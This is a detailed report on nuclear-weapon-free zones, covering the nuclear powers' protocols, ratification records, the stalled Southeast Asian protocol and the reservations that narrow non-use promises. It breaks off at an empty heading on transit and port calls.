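# Security guarantees and arms-control zones that depend on the great powers, from nuclear-weapon-free zones to limits on AI

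## What a nuclear-weapon-free zone is and what outside powers promise it

A nuclear-weapon-free zone is a group of states that ban nuclear weapons from their territory by treaty, accept inspections to verify the ban, and invite outside powers to respect it through separate agreements called protocols. The five existing zones cover most of the Southern Hemisphere and extend as far north as Central Asia. Their members can commit not to build, acquire or host nuclear weapons, but the weapons that threaten them belong to states outside the zone, chiefly the five that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear-armed: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Because those five states decide whether to use their weapons against a zone, its members can only ask them to promise not to.

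### The legal basis

The idea of a nuclear-weapon-free zone is older than the NPT. In 1958 Poland proposed the Rapacki Plan, named after its foreign minister, to keep nuclear weapons out of Poland, Czechoslovakia and the two German states. According to the Arms Control Association's *What is a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone?*, that plan and similar ones from the Soviet Union, Sweden, Finland, Romania and Bulgaria all failed because of the conflict between the superpowers. But Brazil's 1962 proposal for a zone in Latin America gained momentum from the Cuban missile crisis and led to a treaty that opened for signature in February 1967, three years before the NPT entered into force.

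This order of events helps to explain Article VII of the NPT, the clause on which later zones rest. The article protects a right that states were already exercising, to agree with their neighbours on "the total absence of nuclear weapons" from their territory. It does not require the nuclear-weapon states to respect these agreements, so the members of each zone have had to seek that commitment separately.

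In 1975 the UN General Assembly reaffirmed the right to establish nuclear-weapon-free zones and set out criteria for them. *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse, 2026) points out that the prevailing definition since then presupposes a group of states joined by a regional treaty. Mongolia, a single state between Russia and China, has never fitted this definition.

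In 1999 the UN Disarmament Commission adopted guidelines for nuclear-weapon-free zones by consensus. India summarised them in its contribution to the United Nations' *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones in all its aspects* (2025), a compilation of the views of governments and organisations. According to that summary, the states of a region should arrive at the arrangement freely, the initiative should come exclusively from within the region, all of the region's states should take part in the negotiations, and the process should take account of the region's characteristics. An outside power therefore should not impose a zone, and a zone that leaves out an important neighbour is flawed from the start.

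### The treaty among the members

Every nuclear-weapon-free zone has a treaty that binds its members and protocols that bind outside powers. According to *Advancing Regional Security*, which the United States submitted to the UN in 2025, these are separate binding agreements with different parties and provisions, and the nuclear-weapon states cannot join the treaties because they do not belong to the regions. A treaty can therefore operate for decades without any outside power joining its protocol, and a dispute over the protocol does not affect the members' own ban.

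All five treaties forbid members to manufacture, acquire, possess or test nuclear weapons, or to let other states station them on their territory. Members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes under comprehensive safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that no one diverts nuclear material to weapons. The Central Asian treaty also requires its parties to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader means of monitoring and is unrelated to the protocols for outside powers. The treaties run indefinitely, though a member may withdraw on twelve months' notice, or three months' under the Latin American treaty. Members may not attach conditions to their own obligations, but the nuclear-weapon states have done so when joining the protocols.

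The five treaties in force are as follows, with the number of parties that Samuel and colleagues gave in April 2026:

- The Treaty of Tlatelolco covers Latin America and the Caribbean. It opened for signature in 1967 and has 33 parties, which is every state in the region.
- The Treaty of Rarotonga covers the South Pacific. It opened in 1985, entered into force in 1986 and has 14 parties. The latest is the Marshall Islands, where the legacy of American nuclear testing still weighs on politics; it acceded in March 2025.
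- The Treaty of Bangkok covers Southeast Asia. It opened in 1995, entered into force in 1997 and has 11 parties, the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).
- The Treaty of Pelindaba covers Africa. It opened in 1996 but entered into force only in 2009, after the 28th ratification. Of its 53 signatories, 43 have ratified.
- The Central Asian treaty, often named after the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, opened in 2006, entered into force in 2009 and has 5 parties. Two nuclear-weapon states, Russia and China, border the zone.

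That makes 106 states in all. Sources differ on when the Latin American treaty took effect. As Brazil explained in the United Nations compilation, the general rule was that the treaty would enter into force only after every state in the area, every nuclear-weapon state and every outside state with territories there had formally committed. Read strictly, this gave each nuclear power a veto over the zone's existence. But the drafters let signatories waive these requirements, and enough did so for the treaty to take effect in 1969. Latin America therefore had a working ban before it had all the promises meant to accompany it. The Arms Control Association instead dates the treaty's entry into force to 2002, when Cuba became the last state in the region to ratify.

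### What the protocols ask

The protocols make four requests of outside powers, though not every zone makes all four.

Under Additional Protocol II of the Latin American treaty, respecting the zone means that a nuclear-weapon state will not contribute in any way to acts that violate the treaty, for example by helping a member acquire a bomb. The second and best-known undertaking, also in that protocol, is not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties. The protocols for all five zones include this promise. Unlike the others, the Southeast Asian protocol also rules out the use of nuclear weapons anywhere within the zone, which is one reason no nuclear-weapon state has signed it.

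The South Pacific and African zones have a further protocol against nuclear testing. Nuclear tests had taken place in both regions, over a long period in the Pacific and in Africa by France in the Algerian Sahara.

The remaining request is that outside states apply the ban in any territories they govern inside a zone, since the zone would otherwise have gaps. Additional Protocol I to the Latin American treaty asks this of the United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands, and all four have ratified it. The South Pacific equivalent is open to France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the African one to France and Spain. The request extends to the Netherlands and Spain even though they have no nuclear weapons of their own.

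The same protocol number can refer to different commitments in different zones. The promise not to use nuclear weapons is in Protocol II for Latin America and the South Pacific, but in Protocol I for Africa, where Protocol II bans nuclear testing.

The texts limit the protection in two ways, even before any state attaches a condition. First, the non-use promise covers only nuclear weapons, so a nuclear power that invaded a zone member with tanks and aircraft, and made no nuclear threat, would not break it. Second, the protocols on non-use are addressed to five states, although others, including India, also have nuclear weapons. In its contribution to the United Nations compilation, India gave its "unambiguous assurances to respect the existing nuclear-weapon-free zones" and argued that any discussion of zones should include all states that possess nuclear weapons. India has no protocol to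 sign, so these assurances rest on its word.

### Assurances and guarantees

A negative security assurance is a promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against a state. A positive security assurance is a promise to help a state that is attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, though the help may fall well short of fighting. A security guarantee, which is stronger than either, is a commitment to defend the state. The non-use protocols contain only negative assurances. If a zone member's guarantor (the outside power whose promise it relies on) has ratified the protocol, the member can expect that power not to strike it with nuclear weapons, but the protocol doesn't oblige the power to defend it against anyone else.

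Governments sometimes call an assurance a "guarantee", which makes the promise sound stronger than it was. In the same UN compilation, Austria accused Russia of violating the "political security guarantees" given to Ukraine, but it was referring to the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, which has "Security Assurances" in its title.

A negative assurance can also take different legal forms. A state that ratifies a protocol is legally bound by it, while a state that announces the same restraint in a speech, a letter or a statement of doctrine makes a political declaration, which a later government can revise without leaving any treaty. The United States (2025) describes the assurance in its Nuclear Posture Review, the periodic statement of American nuclear doctrine, as a matter of policy, and contrasts it with the legally binding assurances in the zones. It concludes that the two together leave little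 need for a further legal instrument. China disagrees, and wants a global treaty that would give assurances to all states without nuclear weapons.

Mongolia has received only political assurances from the nuclear-weapon states. It declared itself nuclear-weapon-free in 1992 and spent years seeking assurances comparable to those in the protocols. In February 2000 its parliament prohibited the stationing and transit of nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states responded with a joint statement that October and parallel declarations in 2012. Samuel and colleagues, who consulted officials from all the zones, found that the five treated Mongolia as a unique case and worded the 2012 declarations carefully to avoid setting a precedent. They also found plenty of sympathy for Mongolia's policy, but no willingness to give a single state a binding assurance.

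A legally binding assurance can still carry the same conditions as a political one. China observes that the nuclear-weapon states have attached conditions to most of their assurances, whether in national statements, through the Security Council or in zone protocols. The United States describes both its global policy and its protocol commitments as protecting non-nuclear members of the NPT that comply with their non-proliferation obligations. On this reading, ratification makes the American promise harder to abandon but no broader.

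### Who has ratified

A state that signs a protocol signals its intention to join, but it consents to be bound only when it ratifies, which in the United States requires Senate approval. For each zone, the table covers the protocol that contains the promise of non-use. The dates come from the United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties*, a list that runs to December 2020. The report by Samuel and colleagues shows the same pattern in April 2026.

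| Zone | China | France | Russia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean (Tlatelolco) | Ratified 1974 | Ratified 1974 | Ratified 1979 | Ratified 1969 | Ratified 1971 |
| South Pacific (Rarotonga) | Ratified 1988 | Ratified 1996 | Ratified 1988 | Ratified 1997 | Signed only, 1996 |
| Africa (Pelindaba) | Ratified 1997 | Ratified 1996 | Ratified 2011 | Ratified 2001 | Signed only, 1996 |
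| Central Asia | Ratified 2015 | Ratified 2014 | Ratified 2015 | Ratified 2015 | Signed only, 2014 |
| Southeast Asia (Bangkok) | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

The five powers have made 17 of the 25 possible ratifications, but only the 33 parties to the Latin American treaty have a binding promise from all five. Another 62 states, in the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia, have binding promises from four powers, while the United States has signed but not ratified. The 11 states in Southeast Asia have no binding promise from any of the five.

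According to its 2025 submission, the United States has signed but not yet ratified six protocols: three for the South Pacific, two for Africa and one for Central Asia. Older tables do not all agree on the American entry for Central Asia. President Obama sent the South Pacific and African protocols to the Senate in May 2011 and the Central Asian one in April 2015. The State Department tried again in 2023 and 2024, with briefings to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and a letter from the Secretary of State. In the meantime, the global American policy still applies to African and Central Asian states that meet its conditions, but they lack a legal commitment.

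A smaller disagreement is over whether France has joined the African protocol on overseas territories. The United Nations lists France as outside the protocol, whereas the Arms Control Association and Samuel and colleagues record a French ratification. Spain has not joined.

### The UN study of 2024–2026

The only comprehensive UN study of the zones dates from the mid-1970s, when the only zone in a populated region was in Latin America. A group of experts later tried to update the study but could not agree on the text as a whole, particularly its conclusions (United Nations, 1985).

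The second attempt began on 24 December 2024, when the UN General Assembly called for a new study in resolution 79/241, which it adopted by 166 votes to 1. The Assembly asked for a group of up to 25 experts to assess existing and potential zones and recommend ways of strengthening them. The UN was short of money, so the group was cut to 15. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the experts come from countries including China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. UNODA tentatively scheduled the last of their three sessions for July 2026, and the Assembly asked to receive the study at its eighty-first session, which opened in September 2026.

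A search in early October 2026 found neither a published text nor any conclusions about assurances. The demands on the group are easier to establish. In May, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs told diplomats that zone members continue to call for faster ratification of the protocols and for dialogue on the nuclear-weapon states' reservations (Nakamitsu, 2026, *Opening Remarks at Side Event*). Argentina goes further and has urged those states to withdraw the statements they made when joining the Latin American protocols. It regards some of these as reservations that the treaty prohibits. France, which also has an expert in the group, recommends that the study stress the need for dialogue and mutual understanding of each side's security interests.

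## How nuclear powers decide whether to sign, and why Southeast Asia is still waiting

A nuclear power joins a zone's protocol in four steps. It consults the zone's members on the text, signs the protocol, obtains domestic approval to ratify it, and deposits its instrument of ratification with the government or organisation that keeps the treaty. The protocol binds it only after all four steps are complete. It can stop at any step indefinitely, and the zone's members have no legal means of making it continue.

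Consultation alone can take years. The Central Asian states signed their treaty in 2006, but the five powers did not sign its protocol until May 2014. Ratification can take even longer. Russia signed the African protocol in 1996 and ratified it in 2011. Depositing the ratification is usually a formality, but a state can later withdraw it, as Russia did in 2023 with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

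A power can also wait until the commitment suits it. When the South Pacific treaty opened in 1985, France was still testing nuclear weapons in French Polynesia, and one of the treaty's protocols forbids testing in the region. France stayed out for more than ten years. It held its last test on 27 January 1996, signed the protocols on 25 March together with the United Kingdom and the United States, and ratified them that September. By then France planned no more tests, which fits the theory that states sign commitments that barely restrict their plans. The signature still added a legal constraint. President Chirac had ended his predecessor's testing moratorium in 1995 simply by changing policy, whereas a later president who wanted to resume tests in the Pacific would have to break a treaty commitment or withdraw from it.

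### The seven American criteria

The United States has a published list of criteria for deciding whether to support a zone. As the United States explained in its 2025 submission to the UN, the Nixon administration set them out in the early 1970s, during the debate over ratifying the Latin American protocols, and they continue to guide American policy. The criteria are:

- The initiative for the zone comes from the states of the region.
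- All states whose participation is important take part.
- The arrangement provides for adequate verification.
- The zone does not disturb existing security arrangements to the detriment of regional and international security, or limit the right of individual or collective self-defence.
- The zone effectively prohibits its parties from developing or possessing any nuclear explosive device, for whatever purpose.
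- Each party keeps its right to grant or refuse transit to nuclear-powered and nuclear-capable ships and aircraft from outside the zone, including port calls and overflights.
- The zone does not restrict navigation and overflight rights under international law, whether on the high seas or through territorial waters, straits and archipelagos.

The criteria on initiative, participation, verification and explosive devices concern whether the zone will prevent its members from having nuclear weapons. Zone members have no reason to object to them, and the 1999 UN guidelines contain similar principles on initiative and participation. The phrase "for whatever purpose" closes a loophole for nuclear explosives intended for civil engineering, which some governments still hoped to use in the 1970s.

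The other three criteria protect the freedom of action of the United States and its allies. The criterion on security arrangements is that a zone treaty should not require a member to leave an alliance or give up the help of a nuclear-armed ally. This matters to Australia in the South Pacific and to the Philippines and Thailand in Southeast Asia, which all have defence treaties with the United States.

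The criterion on port calls and overflights rules out a zone-wide ban on visits but lets each member decide for itself. In the South Pacific zone, New Zealand refuses entry to nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships under its own law, while Australia admits American warships. The criterion refers to "nuclear-capable" ships because the United States generally neither confirms nor denies whether a ship carries nuclear weapons. A common ban would force it to disclose this or keep its ships away.

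The criterion on navigation goes further, since it protects rights that zone members could not refuse even individually. It mentions archipelagic sea lanes passage, a right established by the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so American officials must have updated at least the wording since Nixon's time. Southeast Asia contains two large archipelagic states, Indonesia and the Philippines, and some of the world's busiest straits, so its zone was the most likely of all to run into difficulty over this criterion.

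### Thirty years before the Senate

The United States may take decades to ratify the protocols to a zone it finds acceptable. It signed the South Pacific and African protocols fifteen years before the White House submitted them to the Senate "with little fanfare", according to the Federation of American Scientists article *Protocols on Nuke Free Zones in Africa, Pacific Sent to Senate* (2011). Successive presidents were responsible for that delay, because the Senate had nothing to vote on until it received the protocols. The Senate has not approved them in the fifteen years since.

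The Central Asian protocol reached the Senate less than a year after the United States signed it. It has stalled there, as the others have, which suggests that submitting them more quickly in 1996 might not have helped.

Approval requires two-thirds of the senators present. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse when a Congress ends, so it can remain before the Foreign Relations Committee indefinitely without a vote. An administration unsure of its majority has good reason not to force a vote, because a formal rejection is harder to reverse than a delay. In October 1999 the Senate voted 48 to 51 on the test-ban treaty, far short of the 67 votes its supporters needed with every senator present.

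The State Department renewed its effort in 2023 and 2024, but all six protocols remain before the Senate. The 2025 US submission reports no vote in response and announces no further attempt.

A signature carries some legal weight. Under the customary law of treaties, a state that has signed an agreement subject to ratification should not act to defeat its object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. An African or Pacific government could invoke this rule against an American nuclear threat. But the rule is much vaguer than the promise in the protocol, and the United States can end the obligation by announcing that it will not ratify.

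### Why the Bangkok protocol is harder to sign

The five powers have not even signed the protocol for Southeast Asia. The Bangkok Treaty covers its parties' exclusive economic zones and continental shelves as well as their land and territorial waters. An exclusive economic zone extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state controls fishing and other resources there, but foreign ships, including warships, may sail freely. The continental shelf is the seabed over which the coastal state has resource rights, and it can extend farther than the exclusive economic zone.

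According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)*, no earlier zone treaty reached this far out to sea. The area matters because the protocol bans using nuclear weapons anywhere within it, and the nuclear powers understand this to cover weapons fired from inside the zone at targets outside it. On that reading, a submarine in Vietnam's exclusive economic zone could not launch a nuclear missile at a country thousands of kilometres from Southeast Asia. By signing, powers that keep nuclear weapons at sea would accept limits on where their submarines could fire from as well as on whom they could attack. The United Kingdom has particular reason to care, since it keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines.

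The powers also object that the zone's boundaries are unclear. In the South China Sea, the claims of several ASEAN members overlap with one another and with China's, so the limits of their exclusive economic zones and continental shelves are uncertain. A power that signed would not know how much of the sea its promise covered.

The dispute over shipping is harder to assess. The powers fear that the treaty could restrict the passage of nuclear-powered ships, but Article 2 states that nothing in it prejudices rights under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, including freedom of the high seas and passage through straits and archipelagos. The treaty also lets each member decide whether to allow visits by foreign ships and aircraft. As written, these provisions meet most of what the American criteria require on transit. According to NTI, however, the United States found the language on port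 calls ambiguous. It was also concerned about what right protocol parties would have to be represented before the bodies that oversee the treaty. That concern has some logic, because those bodies could interpret an agreement that binds the powers without any of them being represented.

ASEAN could satisfy the nuclear powers on shipping by clarifying the text, but removing the sea areas, or the ban on using nuclear weapons within them, would shrink the zone. That would be a real loss for states whose territory is largely islands and the water between them.

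### The signing planned for 2012

In May 2010 US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced that her government was ready to consult the zone's members about the protocol. In August 2011 officials from all five powers met ASEAN representatives to discuss it, for the first time in nearly ten years. China had already said it was willing to ratify, but the other four still objected to the treaty's geographical scope. That November, ASEAN announced that it and the five powers had settled their substantive differences and that only procedural matters remained. The United States expected to sign in 2012.

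ASEAN planned to complete three documents in Phnom Penh in July 2012: its own statement on the protocol, a memorandum of understanding with China, and the protocol itself, which all five powers would sign. Before the ceremony, some of the powers indicated that they would attach statements, including reservations, to their signatures. On 8 July the zone's Commission, which consists of the ASEAN foreign ministers, postponed the signing until November so that it could review the texts. China was due to sign its memorandum on 10 July, but ASEAN put that off too until it had resolved the matter. None of the powers signed at the November summit either.

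Sources disagree on how many powers were responsible for the deadlock. ASEAN's account, published as UNODA's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, attributes it to declarations and reservations from Russia, France and the United Kingdom. NTI also includes the United States for 2012. The American submission helps to explain the discrepancy. It refers to a statement that the United States would make on ratifying, which ASEAN may not count as a reservation, and to a decade of work to allay ASEAN's concerns about that statement.

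The United States argues that such statements are an accepted part of treaty practice and have done no practical harm to zones where states have made them. In its view, a statement made at signature only gives notice of what the state intends to attach at ratification, when it would take legal effect. It also says zone members should check each statement against the purpose of the protocol and the principles of the treaty, and politically oppose any that is incompatible with them. By this argument, ASEAN could have held the ceremony and objected afterwards.

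ASEAN had reason to hesitate. The United States acknowledges that some of the statements powers have attached to other protocols appear to make the promise not to use nuclear weapons depend on criteria that zone members must meet. Once a power has joined on its own terms, members have little to bargain with. Argentina is still asking for the withdrawal of statements made decades ago. In Phnom Penh, ASEAN was able to refuse to proceed, but doing so also delayed signature by China, which had not been among the powers proposing reservations.

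### Signing one at a time

For more than a decade ASEAN sought to have all five powers sign together without reservations, which let the least willing power block the rest. In July 2023 its foreign ministers agreed to explore letting a willing power sign alone, provided it first gave a formal written assurance that it would make no reservations. ASEAN would continue talks with the others. The ministers relaxed only the requirement that the powers act together, though the account published by UNODA calls the new approach pragmatic and flexible. Requiring a written assurance made the ban on reservations stricter, presumably to avoid another surprise like that of 2012.

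China was the obvious candidate to sign. In July 2025, during ASEAN meetings in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, said that China would sign as soon as all the documentation was ready, according to Newswav's *Individual nuclear weapon states invited to sign SEANWFZ*. Earlier that month, he had reportedly said that Russia was also ready to sign and that the United States was still reviewing the treaty. But Russia may be ready to sign only with reservations, and ASEAN blames the deadlock on the reservations of Russia and two other powers.

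Some of the remaining work was ASEAN's own. The Indonesian news agency Antara reported that Indonesia's foreign minister, Sugiono, welcomed China's readiness to sign without reservation and urged ASEAN to speed up the technical documents and memoranda of understanding. A memorandum with China was also part of the 2012 package. If such a memorandum dealt with how the protocol applied in disputed waters, China could sign without a formal reservation and still get some of what a reservation would give it.

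ASEAN had not yet fully committed to the new approach. In their joint communiqué of July 2025, quoted by Malaysia's national news agency, Bernama, the ministers said that officials "continue to explore the possibility" of individual signatures, which was close to the wording of two years before. The leaders went slightly further at their summit in Cebu on 8 May 2026 (chair's statement, ASEAN 2026). GMA News reported that they welcomed any nuclear-weapon state willing to sign and ratify the protocol without reservations, and encouraged ASEAN's experts to meet those of the nuclear powers.

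The next opportunity came when the zone's Commission met in Manila on 20 July 2026 (Myanmar Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Myanmar delegation led by Permanent Secretary of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The agenda included accession to the protocol, according to Bernama's *Security, Human Rights Top ASEAN Topics During 59th AMM And Related Meetings*. ASEAN's summary afterwards covered discussion of the zone's plan of action for 2023–2027 and cooperation with other zones, but ASEAN announced no signature. The foreign ministers of China, Russia and the United States were all in Manila that week, according to Gokce's *ASEAN meetings in Manila demonstrate consensus-building capacity amid geopolitical uncertainty* (2026), so a signing ceremony would not have been difficult to arrange if the documents had been ready.

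ASEAN leaders met again in Manila in November. The Tribune's *ASEAN Summit*, which covers the first day, reports that they adopted or noted about 100 documents, but none of those it describes concerns the zone. The leaders also acknowledged that they would miss their target for completing a code of conduct with China for the South China Sea. Three of the four main disagreements remain unresolved, including whether the code will be legally binding. The code is meant to regulate behaviour at sea and would not draw maritime boundaries, so completing it would not resolve the powers' objection about the limits of the zone.

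A Chinese signature, followed by ratification, would give the zone's 11 members their first binding promise from any nuclear power. It would do little to persuade France or the United Kingdom to sign, because their objections do not depend on what China does. An American signature would not be enough on its own, because the protocol would also need approval from the Senate, where six others are already waiting.

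### Settling for less, or making the treaty wait

Mongolia, by contrast, settled for political assurances. It has reinforced them, as Samuel and colleagues note, by returning repeatedly to the UN General Assembly, which first recognised its status in a resolution in 2000. In their 2012 declarations, the five powers reaffirmed their assurances and said they intended to respect Mongolia's nuclear-weapon-free status and not to contribute to any act that would violate it. These commitments resemble those in a protocol but are not legally binding.

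Agreement was easier to reach on a political declaration because it needs no ratification. The United States did not need Senate approval, and the powers could settle the wording among themselves and with a single government. Mongolia obtained a statement addressed specifically to it from all five powers within about a decade of declaring itself nuclear-weapon-free. Southeast Asia has held out for a binding promise for three decades and has no equivalent, although its states, as NPT members, benefit from the powers' general political assurances. Following Mongolia's course would carry a risk for ASEAN, however, because the powers would have less reason to ratify anything if they could satisfy the zone with a declaration.

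The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions, enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The rule was meant to ensure that no country with the technical means to build a bomb stayed outside the treaty, but it also gave each of the 44 a veto over its entry into force. At the end of 2023, nine ratifications were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed, and Russia had just withdrawn its ratification.

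In September 2018, Thailand became the last of ASEAN's then ten members to ratify the test-ban treaty. Only Indonesia and Vietnam are among the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, so the other eight ratifications brought it no closer. Its monitoring stations already operate, but no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. The Bangkok Treaty has no comparable condition, and its own ban has bound its members since 1997 without a signature from any nuclear power.

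## What reservations and disputed territory remove from the promise

A nuclear power that ratifies a protocol usually files a statement listing the circumstances in which it will not consider itself bound. The five powers' 17 ratifications therefore do not all carry the same promise. Under the same article of the African protocol, a state such as Ghana has one promise from China, a narrower one from the United Kingdom and a differently worded one from France.

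### Reservations and interpretative declarations

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a reservation as a statement, whatever it is called, by which a state signing or ratifying a treaty aims to exclude or modify the legal effect of part of the treaty as it applies to that state. An interpretative declaration only explains how the state understands a provision, for example that "territory" includes the territorial sea. If a nuclear power declares itself released from its commitments when a zone member attacks it together with another nuclear power, that is a reservation even under the heading "declaration", because it adds an exception that the protocol does not contain.

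States may attach reservations to a treaty unless the treaty forbids them or the reservations are incompatible with its object and purpose. The central purpose of a non-use protocol is to protect zone members from nuclear attack, so reserving a general right to use nuclear weapons against them would be incompatible with it. An exception for a member that goes to war in partnership with a nuclear power is easier to defend, because that member has brought a nuclear power into the conflict. No court has ruled on whether any of the nuclear powers' statements are valid. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called them reservations and noted that members of the Latin American and South Pacific zones had not objected.

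The usual procedure for objecting does not fit these protocols well. Under the convention, the other parties to an agreement have the right to object, but zone members are not parties to the protocols. This may be why the United States advises zone members to oppose an incompatible statement politically.

The Latin American treaty forbids reservations, and its Additional Protocol II applies the same ban to the nuclear powers. According to *The Role of Extraregional States in the Middle East WMD-Free Zone* (Kane and Opatowski, 2025), the powers instead made "clarifying" statements that in practice limit what they promised. The United Nations' list of the protocols, however, records that the powers ratified Protocol II with "certain reservations and declarations attached".

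### The conditions each power has attached

The oldest condition concerns a zone member that attacks with a nuclear power's help. When the United Kingdom ratified the Latin American protocol in 1969, it said it would be free to reconsider its commitment if a member committed aggression with a nuclear-weapon state's support. Its statements on the South Pacific and African protocols in the 1990s cover fewer victims but release it from the commitment outright. Under them, the United Kingdom "will not be bound" if a member, in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon state, attacks the United Kingdom, its dependent territories, its forces, its allies or a state to which it has a security commitment.

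The American declaration of 1971, reproduced in the United Nations' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1971), is less direct. It treats an attack by a member "assisted by a nuclear-weapon state" as incompatible with that member's own obligations under the treaty. It does not specify what the United States could then do, but it implies that the United States would no longer owe the member its promise. The United States also undertook to treat the territories of outside states that joined Protocol I, such as the Dutch islands in the Caribbean, as if they belonged to zone members, although Protocol II did not require this.

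France has declared for all four zones that nothing in the protocols impairs its right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. This is the broadest of the conditions, since it does not require the attacker to have a nuclear ally and almost any attack on France or an ally would qualify.

Other conditions concern conduct in peacetime. The United Kingdom does not consider itself bound by its promise to a member in material breach of its non-proliferation obligations. China, in its statement on the South Pacific protocols, reserved the right to reconsider its promise if zone members or other nuclear-weapon states grossly violated the treaty and its protocols and so endangered China's security. On that wording, Fiji or Samoa could lose China's promise because of something the United States did. The United Kingdom has also reserved the right to withdraw from the African and Central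 Asian protocols if the spread of other weapons of mass destruction makes it necessary.

The table summarises the conditions that Kane and Opatowski record for the four zones with ratified protocols. The United States has ratified only the protocols for the Latin American zone.

| Condition | China | France | Russia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear power's help | – | – | Latin America, South Pacific, Africa | Latin America, South Pacific, Africa | Latin America |
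| Self-defence or armed attack in general | – | All four zones | Central Asia | – | – |
| Breach of the zone treaty or of non-proliferation duties | Latin America, South Pacific | – | Latin America, South Pacific | South Pacific, Africa, Central Asia | – |
| Other weapons of mass destruction | – | – | – | Africa, Central Asia | – |
| Visits or transit by nuclear weapons | – | – | South Pacific, Central Asia | – | – |
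| Excluded territory | – | – | Africa | Africa | – |

Kane and Opatowski write that all five powers have reserved a right of self-defence, but they reproduce no such statement from China. They also point out that key terms have no agreed definition. A nuclear power's "support" for an attack, for example, could mean fighting in it, supplying fuel or lending money, and the power that made the promise would decide which of these counted.

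Some powers declared that later amendments to the Latin American treaty would not bind them without their consent. The African protocol avoids a possible dispute over this by including a similar rule in its text. Under Article 3 of *Protocol I to the Pelindaba Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), each power notifies the depositary whether it accepts any change to its obligations.

### Chemical weapons and reprisal

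The United States signed the African protocols in Cairo on 11 April 1996. The same day Robert Bell, a senior official on the National Security Council staff, told reporters that Protocol I would not limit how the United States could respond if a zone member attacked with weapons of mass destruction. Washington suspected that Libya, which had signed the treaty, was building an underground chemical weapons plant. The claimed right to answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones became known as "the Libya scenario", and the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, recorded the reaction to it.

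The legal doctrine of belligerent reprisal could support Bell's position. It allows a state at war to respond to an enemy's unlawful act with a proportionate act that would otherwise be unlawful, in order to make the enemy stop. A chemical attack could then release a nuclear power from its promise even if that power had made no reservation, and the exception would apply in every zone. But a promise of non-use is meant to hold in war, when each side is likely to accuse the other of breaking the law. If any serious violation could suspend the promise, it would give a zone's members little protection when they most needed it.

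Bell made his remark at a press briefing, so it does not have the legal status of a reservation. But *Moving Toward 'Legally Binding' Negative Security Assurances*, a letter published by the Arms Control Association, notes that two years later he spoke of American promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states as if they were legally binding, although State Department lawyers had earlier concluded that they were only political.

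In 2010 the Obama administration narrowed American policy by giving up the threat of nuclear retaliation for chemical or biological attacks by states that belonged to the NPT and complied with it, but it reserved the right to reconsider this for biological weapons. When it sent the African and South Pacific protocols to the Senate the following year, the White House said they would extend this policy to members "in good standing" with their non-proliferation obligations, according to Nurja's *Obama Submits NWFZ Protocols to Senate*. Obama assured the senators that the protocols required no changes in American law, policy or practice.

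### One attack, five answers

Suppose an African state has ratified the Treaty of Pelindaba and complies with its non-proliferation obligations, then sends troops to join a nuclear-armed ally in a conventional attack on another country. *Protocol I To The African Nuclear Weapon Free Zone Treaty* forbids the use of nuclear weapons against "any Party to the Treaty" and makes no exception for a party at war. Whether the promise still covers the African state depends on which power made it and, in most cases, on which country the allies attack.

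- **United Kingdom:** The promise lapses if the victim is the United Kingdom, one of its territories, its forces, an ally or a state it has committed itself to defend. If the victim is a country with no such connection, the promise still holds.
- **Russia:** The result is much the same for an attack on Russia, its forces or its allies. But the statement Russia made on ratifying in 2011 also covers an aggressor that merely has alliance obligations to a nuclear state, so the African state might lose the promise even if its ally stayed at home.
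- **France:** If the victim is France or a state that France is helping to defend, France can invoke Article 51. It could do so even if the African state had attacked alone. An attack on an unrelated country would not affect the promise unless France joined in that country's defence.
- **China:** The promise still holds, even if the victim is China. Kane and Opatowski list no Chinese condition on the African protocol, and China describes itself as the only nuclear-weapon state with an unconditional non-use commitment.
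- **United States:** There is no ratified promise to lapse. The political assurance still covers the African state, because its only conditions are NPT membership and compliance. If the Senate ever approves the protocol, however, the United States could attach the condition it attached in Latin America.

It also matters who the ally is. The British statement refers to a "nuclear-weapon State", which under the NPT means one of the five recognised powers, so the British promise would arguably still protect a state that attacked alongside India. Russia's 2011 text, by contrast, uses the looser term "nuclear state".

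Losing the promise would not by itself make a nuclear strike on the African state lawful. A power acting in self-defence must still use only necessary and proportionate force, and the laws of war still protect civilians. But the African state would lose a specific prohibition and have to rely on general rules that the nuclear powers interpret for themselves.

### Transit, port calls and secrecy

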